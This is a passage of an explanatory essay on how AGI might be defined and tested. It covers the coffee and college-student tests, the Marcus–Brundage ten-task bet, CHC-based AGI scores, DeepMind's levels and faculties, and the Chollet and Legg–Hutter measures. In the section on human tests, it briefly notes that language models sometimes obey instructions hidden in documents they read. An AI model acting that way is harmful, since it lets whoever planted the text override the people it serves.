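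Other evidence on unfamiliar homes is mixed. In *Where Autonomy Works* (February 2026), Rivière and Denain assessed six household tasks and found that robots were reasonably reliable in new homes at only two, folding laundry and tidying. They placed cooking at the "early research stage" and listed unfamiliar appliance controls among the unsolved problems. *Robo-Harness K1* (2026) describes a system that used Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash to control a robot in simulated kitchens, with no extra training on those kitchens. It succeeded in two of 30 attempts at coffee-making tasks. It failed all ten attempts to press the button on the coffee machine.

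Newer models have also done badly when they had to decide for themselves what needed doing. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated robots broad assignments such as preparing dinner or getting ready for guests. The best system, which combined GPT-6 Astra with a model trained to control robots, made 15.4% of the possible progress on average. Astra without the second model scored 8.7% on a smaller set of assignments in simulation and 6.0% on the same set in a real home. The coffee test requires an unfamiliar home, but the researchers had recorded their training demonstrations in this one. The robots also received a navigation map that filled in as they explored.

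Much of the difficulty was physical. A robot run by Gemini 4 Argon touched the right object 80% of the time when inferring which drink or snack a user would want, but scored 29.2% on tasks that required handling objects. Mao and colleagues observed that the models often gave sensible instructions, but the robots got stuck on a single task, repeatedly retrying it with adjusted movements.

In an informal experiment, *can claude teach me to make coffee*, a person carried out the instructions of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a model from 2025, so the test did not depend on a robot's hands. Claude made three mistakes that it could not recover from without human help, on a job that would take an experienced person about seven minutes (the post's guess). If such mistakes occur at random at that rate, one every 2.3 minutes of human work, the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person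 about 1.6 minutes. A single trial is weak evidence, and newer models may well do better, but the result suggests that robots' poor dexterity was not the only obstacle.

### The robot college student

For his other test, Goertzel said he would accept that AGI exists when a robot can enrol in a human university, take classes as people do, and get its degree. The university already provides the tasks, the judges and the pass mark, and the other students serve as a comparison. A degree takes years, so the robot has to remember what it learned in the first year and build on it in the third. It must also follow lectures, write essays, work in groups and, in many subjects, handle laboratory equipment.

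A student without a body could skip the laboratory and the walk to class, which would make the test something like an online degree. Adams and colleagues describe a secondary school version in which the student appears only as a figure on a screen in a real classroom. Recording equipment converts speech and gestures into symbols for it, or hidden staff may do so if the equipment cannot. The examiners assess the student's answers, how it approaches problems and how it gets on with its classmates. They might also measure whether its presence helps or hinders the other students' learning. This version leaves out sight, hearing and movement, so it tests much less than Goertzel's robot student test, but it keeps the part that most people associate with education.

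Language models can already do much of the assessed work in university courses. In 2024, researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, reported that GPT-4 correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had collected from 50 of the university's courses. In 2025, Gokul Puthumanaillam and Melkior Ornik of the University of Illinois put ChatGPT through a whole semester of a course on control systems. They gave it the homework, programming tasks, projects and exams with minimal effort, as a lazy student might. It scored 82%, a B, against a class average of about 85%, and did worst on open-ended projects.

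Neither study carried out Goertzel's test, because people chose the material and passed it to the model, and a single course is a small part of a degree. More fundamentally, a degree shows that a person can learn because most students start without knowing the subject, whereas a model trained on the textbooks may know most of it before the first lecture. The test would show more if the university taught something new, such as a newly invented language.

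Muehlhauser listed the operational definitions in what he thought was increasing order of difficulty, ranking the coffee test as easier than the college test. That order now looks wrong for machines, at least if the college test can be taken without a body. ChatGPT can earn a B in an engineering course, but no robot has shown that it can make coffee in whatever house it is sent to. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that machines often find adult reasoning easier than the perception and movement of a small child. Judging how much intelligence a task takes by how hard people find it is therefore risky.

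### The argument from AI-complete problems

The best argument for a single-task test is that some problems may be impossible to solve without solving the rest of AI as well. Computer scientists call such problems "AI-complete". Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, quotes a 1991 definition from the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, which gives human-level vision and human-level understanding of language as examples. Language is a plausible example. To translate "she put the letter in the drawer and locked it" into French, you have to know that people lock drawers, not letters, because the two nouns differ in gender and the French must agree with the one "it" refers to. There is no obvious limit to how much knowledge of this kind a translator might need.

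The term "AI-complete" imitates "NP-complete" in the theory of computation, where a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for a whole class of others. Yampolskiy makes the analogy precise by imagining a "human oracle" that can do whatever any human mind can do. A problem is AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and a reasonably fast program could translate every other problem the oracle can solve into it. By this definition the Turing test is AI-complete, because the judge can pose any of those problems as a question. Chess isn't AI-complete, because the starting position on a chessboard can hold too little information to encode them all.

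The coffee test does not prove general intelligence either. A coffee-making task can't include a question about tax law, so a robot that could make coffee anywhere might know nothing about tax. A degree comes closer, but it normally covers only one or two subjects.

Even an AI-complete task may not make a good test. The definition concerns a machine that can solve every instance of the problem, but an examiner sees only a sample. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in games where the judges seldom asked about anything difficult. Yampolskiy also lists machine translation among the problems that are probably AI-complete. Language models now translate well enough for most everyday purposes, but they still lack some human abilities. Useful translation evidently requires much less than general intelligence, though flawless translation may require it.

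### Chess and driverless cars

Experts have been wrong about which tasks require general intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three of the founders of AI, wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". As late as 1976, the statistician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, largely by examining about 200 million positions a second, but it could do almost nothing except play chess.

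Newell, Shaw and Simon had allowed that there might be a very effective way to play chess that was as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg, though they saw none in sight. A machine that used it might play excellent chess without teaching us anything about how people think.

Muehlhauser's other example is the driverless car. He wrote in 2013 that if he had been an AI scientist in the 1960s, he might have thought a car as capable as Google's would show that AGI had arrived. Such a car has to act on its own, at high speed, in a complicated and uncertain world. But Google relied on what he calls "cheats", such as mapping the roads in great detail in advance. People who learn to drive in one city can drive in another without such maps. Robotaxis now carry paying passengers, but Rivière and Denain note that they still work under geographical constraints.

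Any task chosen as a test because only general minds can do it now may later be done by a machine designed for that task alone. In 1958, chess seemed to be a sign of general intelligence because everyone who played it well could also hold a conversation and learn a new trade. People wrongly assumed that a machine that played good chess would have those abilities too.

The claim that nobody could afford to cheat on the coffee test has the same weakness, because what developers can afford changes. Physical Intelligence trained an earlier model, π0.5, on data from about 104 homes. A company with enough money could record people making coffee in 10,000 kitchens and train a robot only on those recordings. The robot might then pass without being able to make toast. Or, in learning to cope with so many kitchens, it might have learned something it could use for other chores, as Adams and colleagues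 expected. The coffee test wouldn't reveal which had happened, but a judge could find out by asking the robot for toast without warning.

### Ten tasks instead of one

An obvious fix is to use several very different tasks. On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published a bet on whether AI systems would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus bet that they would not. The loser will donate to charity, $2,000 if it is Marcus and $20,000 if it is Brundage. Both agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence. They said that four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two require an expert, and four are at the limit of human ability, and they seem to have listed the tasks in that order.

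| Task | Apparent comparator |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about the plot and characters | Ordinary adult |
| Do the same for new novels, going beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | Ordinary adult |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
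| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | Best in the world |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Best in the world |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Best in the world |
| Convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Best in the world |

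A system that did all six ordinary and expert tasks would still fail, because passing requires at least two of the last four. Hardly any human being could pass, so failure would be weak evidence that a machine falls short of human level, as with Nilsson's full list of jobs. The list also leaves out physical tasks, including making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, which Marcus had proposed earlier. He and Brundage didn't want the bet to depend on robot hardware, and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

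The bet is still open, and nobody appears to have scored a system on all ten tasks. Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would manage more than four by the end of that year, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. Some of the hardest tasks have since seen progress. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, and that GPT-6 Astra then put the proof into checkable form. If the proof survives scrutiny, the judges may have to decide whether it counts as Nobel-calibre. One success would not be enough for the proof-conversion task. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original wording, Marcus and Brundage suggested requiring the system to convert all the proofs in a test set of 20 papers from different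 areas of mathematics.

A collection of narrow programs could pass a list of tasks, just as it could pass Nilsson's list of jobs. Adams and colleagues call this the "big switch statement" approach. Marcus and Brundage rule out ten completely separate systems and let the judges consider how general the winning system is. But they allow some tailoring, and suggest a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Over ten tasks, that comes to $10 million and about two years of one person's time, which is enough for a good deal of task-specific engineering.

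A robot may soon complete most of the tasks on a published list. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson posted 15 household tasks for humanoid robots, such as opening a door with a key and spreading peanut butter. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that a robot from Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. According to Rivière and Denain, the company collected less than nine hours of task-specific data for most of the tasks, and the robot's success rate averaged about 52%. Holson was impressed but warned that the same robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock.

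The Marcus-Brundage list is less exposed than Holson's to training aimed at the test, because several of its tasks require new material. A company can train a model to discuss films in general, but it can't train it on a film that nobody has made yet. A model that can discuss any new film has the ability the task is meant to measure, however its developers trained it. Developers could still neglect abilities that none of the ten tasks involves, as Goodhart's law would predict, so eight successes would be weaker evidence of those abilities.

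Adams and colleagues recommended a few dozen related tasks, each fairly broad, in surroundings that the developers don't know in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool instead of a particular one. Judges could also keep some of the tasks secret until the developers have submitted their system. Holson could have published a few of his challenges as examples and held back the rest. Instead, he has released a new and harder list, which robotics companies can train for as they did for the first.

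## Can AGI be scored against human mental abilities?

A list of tasks may leave out an ability that matters. Psychologists have spent more than a century cataloguing people's mental abilities, and some AI researchers now use that catalogue to decide what an AGI should be able to do. They score a machine on each ability, so the result also shows which abilities the machine lacks.

The most detailed attempt is *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by 33 authors led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. The paper defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its abilities (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025). It scores AI systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

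### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The catalogue comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Its main method is factor analysis, in which researchers give many tests to many people and look for scores that rise and fall together. For example, people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads tend to be good at other spatial puzzles too, so researchers infer that both depend on a common ability.

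The theory has three layers. The bottom layer consists of dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering pairs of unrelated things. These group into broad abilities, such as reasoning or visual processing. The top layer is a general factor that accounts for the correlations among the broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues say that almost all major intelligence tests given to one person at a time now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly. They chose it because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's main developers, is a co-author of their paper.

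### From human tests to a score

Hendrycks and colleagues divide intelligence into ten domains, each weighted 10%. The table shows a typical task from each domain and the points earned by OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
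| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around fixed dates and direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone you met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
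| Visual processing | Pick out the shape that matches a rotated one | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Some tasks come almost unchanged from human tests. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the candidate sorts cards by an unstated rule and has to infer it from being told "right" or "wrong". Other tasks test for weaknesses typical of machines. A question about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place, checks whether a model will invent an answer. Four of the ten points for memory retrieval depend on avoiding such inventions, and both models scored zero on them.

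The definition specifies tasks but not a fixed set of questions. Anyone can assess a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a good score on an existing dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they recommend rephrasing questions in case a developer has trained on them. This should protect the test from what happened to SWE-bench Verified, whose questions leaked into training data. However, two examiners can give the same system different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and let readers decide whether an examiner's judgment is reasonable, but an operational definition is supposed to prevent that kind of disagreement.

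*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that CHC theory specifies which domains to test, but not how to adapt the human tests, which memory aids to allow, or how to weight and combine the results. The weights alone can change the total a good deal. For example, three of the ten domains concern memory. If an examiner merged them into one and weighted the resulting eight domains equally, GPT-5 would score 65% instead of 57%.

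The human standard is also more demanding than it sounds. One sample question is about the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, and calculus is worth two points, so many university graduates would lose marks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, and that a college degree isn't enough to reach it. But they test only abilities that well-educated individuals often have, so a machine doesn't have to match everybody's skills at once, as it does with Nilsson's list of jobs.

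### Where the models lose points

GPT-5's scores are uneven, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none in long-term memory storage. Of the 43 points it lost, 22 were in the three memory domains. The other large losses were seven points for speed and six for vision.

A zero for memory storage means that the model can't learn anything lasting from its experience. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) attributes this to developers freezing models after training. Adam Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, thinks memory storage is the only gap that needs a breakthrough, perhaps on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024. He expects ordinary engineering to close the others. On a test of spatial reasoning, for instance, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% a year later, against a human average of 88.9%. But on a test of judging whether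 events in a video are physically possible, the best models in 2025 did only slightly better than chance.

Nobody appears to have published a score for a 2026 model. In August 2026 the Hendrycks and colleagues website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Co-author Gary Marcus has used the 57% score to argue that AGI has not arrived, but that score is for a model now several generations old. Khoja has estimated a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast, but gave no new score.

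### Nine strong abilities and a zero

Adding up the ten domain scores is the same as taking their arithmetic mean, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Suppose a machine scores 90% in nine domains and zero in memory storage. Its arithmetic mean is 81%, which looks close to human level. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and inverts the result, lowers the total even more than the geometric mean when some scores are low but above zero.

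| Score in the tenth domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 81% | 57% | 9% |
| 10% | 82% | 72% | 50% |
| 50% | 86% | 85% | 83% |

The arithmetic mean barely changes when the machine goes from no memory to a little. The geometric mean is too sensitive, because it jumps from 0% to 57% when the machine gains one percentage point in its weakest domain, and an examiner could easily make an error of that size.

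Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. All three means belong to one family, in which you raise each score to a power *p*, average the results, and then undo the power. When *p* is 1 this gives the arithmetic mean, when *p* is −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean. As *p* falls, weak abilities pull the total down more. Fourati calculates the score for every *p* from −1 to 1 and takes the average, which is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. (His arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58%, one point above the current figure.)

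These numbers depend on how Fourati treats zeros. He replaces each zero with one millionth, because a single true zero would make the geometric mean 0%. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, while a floor of 1% would give it about 39%. He also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a hard set of visual puzzles, where versions of the model got about 10% and 18%. But a benchmark's scores depend on how difficult its designers made the questions, so the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

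The total score also depends on how finely the examiner divides the abilities, because narrower divisions make it more likely that one ability will score zero and sharply lower the total. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning is an average that includes a zero for inferring unstated rules from feedback. Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean would reduce that 70% to 19%.

The choice of mean depends on how one thinks a weakness affects the rest of a mind. Fourati thinks that abilities depend on each other, so a system that fails completely at memory or perception can't be general, whatever its average. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to agree when they compare a mind to an engine held back by its worst part, although they calculate their total by adding up the scores for each ability. They concede that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would be badly impaired, and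 they recommend publishing the individual scores alongside the total.

Human cases support both sides. A blind mathematician would score close to zero for visual processing, which would bring her geometric mean close to zero, but nobody would doubt that she has general intelligence. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form most new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, scored 112 on a later intelligence test, where the average is 100. He could hold a conversation and solve puzzles, but he needed care for the rest of his life. Some weaknesses evidently limit a person much more than others, and these formulas reflect that only if the examiner gives the domains different weights.

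Requiring a minimum score in every domain would be simpler than using any of the means. Khoja's threshold of 95% already implies such a minimum. Each domain is worth ten points, and a system that scores above 95% has lost fewer than five points in total, so it must have more than half marks in every domain. A system with no memory storage at all could meet a threshold of 90%.

### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's best-known proposal puts systems in a grid instead of giving them a percentage. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper usually known as "Levels of AGI", reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. A definition should:

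- judge what a system can do, and ignore how it does it;
- require both generality and good performance;
- cover cognitive tasks and the ability to learn new ones, but not physical tasks;
- ask whether a system could do the work, even if nobody has deployed it;
- use tasks that people value in real life;
- describe stages on the way to AGI as well as the end point.

The fourth principle resembles Nilsson's amendment to his employment test. The second is a reply to Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that language models were already AGIs because they could discuss almost any subject. Morris and colleagues answered that a model that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong is general but not good enough.

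The rows of the grid are levels of performance, and the columns separate narrow systems from general ones. These are the placements in the paper:

| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Crowdsourcing sites, where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
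| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill. A machine's written English, for example, is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. A machine must meet a level's standard on most cognitive tasks to reach that level as a general system, but it may do better or worse on the rest. The language models of September 2023 were Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, so Morris and colleagues classed them as "Emerging AGI". They thought "Competent AGI" best matched what most earlier authors meant by AGI.

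Competent AGI would already exceed any individual in breadth. A typical lawyer is at about the 50th percentile of lawyers in legal work, but far below the 50th percentile of doctors in medicine or of programmers in programming. The phrase "most cognitive tasks" is also vague. If it means more than half, a system could qualify while failing at nearly half of those tasks. However, a system with GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage could not easily qualify on its other strengths, because Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite for generality.

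Morris and colleagues described their placements as approximate, because classifying a system unambiguously would require a standard set of tasks, which did not exist.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues), which proposes a procedure for measuring a system against people but does not include a finished set of tests. Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg worked on both this paper and the earlier levels.

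Their taxonomy draws on a wider range of psychology and neuroscience than CHC theory alone. It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what you know and monitoring your own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

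An examiner would first test the system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be secret, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The examiner would calculate the percentage of people the system beat on each faculty. These people would be easier to beat at specialised work than the skilled adults in the levels.

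Burnell and colleagues do not combine the ten results into a total. They say that a system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. This comes close to requiring a system to reach the human median on every faculty. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them (0.5¹⁰). Human abilities correlate, so the real share must be higher, but it is probably still a small minority. Failing this test would therefore be poor evidence that a system is less intelligent than an ordinary person.

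The profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems because most of the tests are missing. Burnell and colleagues say existing benchmarks are insufficient, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are also public, so developers may have trained on them. Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier attempts to measure progress, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with people and don't cover the full breadth of human cognition.

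Google launched a contest with $200,000 in prizes to fill the gaps. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) invited researchers to design tests for five faculties: executive functions and the four with large gaps. Entrants had a month, and Google promised the results for 1 June. A contest can produce good individual tests, but somebody still has to collect the human scores and persuade rival companies to accept the result. Three years after Morris and colleagues proposed the levels, there appears to be no agreed set of tests for assigning a system to one.

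### Do human tests work on machines?

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, objects to any test that rewards skill without considering how the system acquired it. Another objection is that human tests may lack construct validity for machines, meaning that they may not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person.

Ernest Davis's warning about giving machines exams designed for people applies at least as much to intelligence tests. A psychologist who gives someone a shape puzzle can assume that the person sees the shapes and remembers the instructions, so the test needs to measure only what varies between people.

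Each puzzle in Raven's Progressive Matrices, for example, shows a grid of patterns with one missing, and the candidate works out the rule and picks the pattern that completes it. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models did worse than most people on the pictures, but scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people when the same puzzles were described in words. The models' low scores on the pictures were therefore mostly evidence of weak vision, whereas a low score from a person with good eyesight is evidence of weak reasoning. Similarly, an engineer found that models did much worse on ARC-AGI puzzles when he made the grids larger without changing the logic, a change people would hardly notice.

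Factor analysis also misses any ability in which people don't differ. If everyone in a sample could do something equally well, it would not affect the correlations, and no factor would appear for it. Nearly all adults know that an instruction in a letter they are reading aloud is not an order to them, so intelligence tests don't check for this. Language models, however, sometimes obey instructions hidden in documents. Hendrycks and colleagues added some abilities of this kind, including knowledge of commonsense facts that any adult knows, but they had to think of each one, which a systematic catalogue was supposed to make unnecessary.

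Abilities may also correlate for a different reason in machines than in people. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found that many abilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computing used to train them. Larger training runs could improve several separate abilities at once, just as a richer school might have both better musicians and better footballers. Even with these correlations, AI systems can have profiles that hardly ever occur in people, such as GPT-5's full marks in mathematics with no ability to store a memory.

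Human mental categories can be awkward to apply to machines, and speed is an example. It is one of the ten domains in *A Definition of AGI*, and GPT-5 lost more points there than in working memory. In people, quick reactions depend partly on the brain. A machine's reactions also depend on its chips and network connection, so a company could raise the score by buying better hardware. For this reason, Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their list of faculties and suggest reporting it separately.

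Neither group claims that human psychology will fit machines exactly. Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to published criticism of CHC theory and acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and to particular cultures. Burnell and colleagues call their taxonomy a starting point. They think some aspects of human cognition probably won't matter for machines, and that machines will probably have abilities with no human equivalent. Some machines can already perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The best defence of using a list of human abilities is that the aim is to compare machines with people, even if machines work differently. This supports using the list to find what a machine lacks, but a full score would still be weak evidence of AGI unless the examiner also tested for failures that people don't have.

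### Does a notebook count as memory?

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero for long-term memory storage, although ChatGPT has been able to save facts about its users between conversations since 2024. Whether those scores are fair depends on what counts as memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". A developer can put weeks of documents into a model's context window, the text it can process at one time, so that working memory stands in for long-term memory. Or the model can search a database for facts it can't reliably recall. Hendrycks and colleagues object that long contexts require a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fail on tasks that need context built up over days or weeks. They also say that looking up documents is no substitute for learning from experience. For real long-term memory, they suggest, for example, a module that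 continually adjusts the model's weights.

Burnell and colleagues are more permissive. Because they care about what a system does rather than how, they would test how well it keeps track of information over time, regardless of where it stores that information. They would also evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because companies often don't reveal which part does what. They admit that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. And if a system searches the internet during a history test, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. At a minimum, they would require that the people in the comparison have the same tools.

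Up to ten points of the AGI score could depend on this choice. A person or a machine could do some of the tasks, such as recalling yesterday's grocery list, by consulting a saved note. A harder task would distinguish a good memory from well-organized notes. An examiner could have the machine work in an unfamiliar office for a month, correct its mistakes, and then see whether it applies the corrections in situations that its notes don't cover. If it does, it has learned from experience, regardless of where it stores what it learned.

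A test of physical skill measures a robot's equipment as well as its mind. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch so that they measure only "the capabilities of the mind" and not the quality of its motors and sensors. A machine could therefore score 100% on their test without being able to wash dishes, pack boxes or make a cup of coffee. Morris and colleagues say that physical ability makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot as part of the ability they call generation, but their first version doesn't cover touch in detail.

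## Should a test measure skill or the speed of learning?

If developers train a machine on enough examples of each ability on a psychologist's list, it could get full marks for all of them. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks such a score is weak evidence of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can produce skill at any task they know about in advance, by building in the answers or adding training data. He would instead test how efficiently a system learns something that neither it nor its developers had prepared for.

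One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and then beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably. It could also play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. In principle, a program could play a game very well with no neural network and almost no learning. If developers can generate unlimited data for the game, they can fill a table with situations and good moves, and have the program look up the stored situation closest to the current one.

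### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. The measure takes into account what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much it learned from practice (its experience), and how far the test differs from the practice (the generalisation difficulty). Each task contributes roughly this amount to the score:

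skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose Ann and Ben learn a card game that is new to both of them and end up winning equally often. Both have a skill of 1, a generalisation difficulty of 0.5 and priors of 0.1. Ann needs ten hands to learn the game, which count as 0.4 units of experience. Ben needs a hundred because he keeps missing the same lessons. Chollet counts a lesson again each time a learner fails to absorb it, so Ben's experience comes to 1.9. Dividing skill times difficulty by priors plus experience gives Ann 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 and Ben 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25. A test of skill would rate them equal, but on this measure Ann is four times as intelligent. A program with the winning strategy built in would score close to zero because it would have nothing to work out.

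Generalisation difficulty depends on how much a learner has to change the simplest rule that fits its practice examples. Suppose the learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule is to label negative numbers "false" and positive numbers "true". If the next number is −0.1 and its correct label is "true", that rule fails. A learner that kept both examples and chose the label of the nearer one would get it right.

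Nobody can calculate the full formula, because it measures information by the length of the shortest program, and there is no general method for finding that program. Chollet meant it as a guide for designing tests and does not claim that it is the only valid definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) welcomes his definition but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning. An elderly judge who is slow to learn new software may still reason very well about the law. An employer who needs a contract drafted cares whether the system can do it, however much data it took to train. Speed of learning matters more for predicting how a system will handle work it wasn't trained for.

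### Universal intelligence

Chollet wants to compare machines with people on the kinds of tasks people can do. He points out that human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, for example, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a very crude rule. Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that doesn't refer to humans at all. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

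Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning whatever chooses the actions. It can be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
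- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate, of which there are infinitely many.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one of their example environments, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an agent that notices this and changes its guess will earn more. The formula therefore gives some credit for learning, but unlike Chollet's, it doesn't subtract anything for knowledge the agent already had.

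How much speed matters depends on how long the agent has. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 per round, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the quick agent is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. To avoid choosing a time limit themselves, Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in every environment at 1. Each environment then determines whether early or late rewards count for more.

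Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter justify giving simple environments more weight with Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best one. They consider it intelligent to look for simple patterns first, and an agent that does so will usually do well by their measure. The weights also have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and the total could be infinite if they all had the same weight.

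*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions made in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also seem wrong for AGI, because a program that simulated an office would be very long, so the ability to do office work would add almost nothing to the score. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. If switching languages made one environment's description 20 bits shorter and left another's unchanged, their relative weights would change by a factor of about a million.

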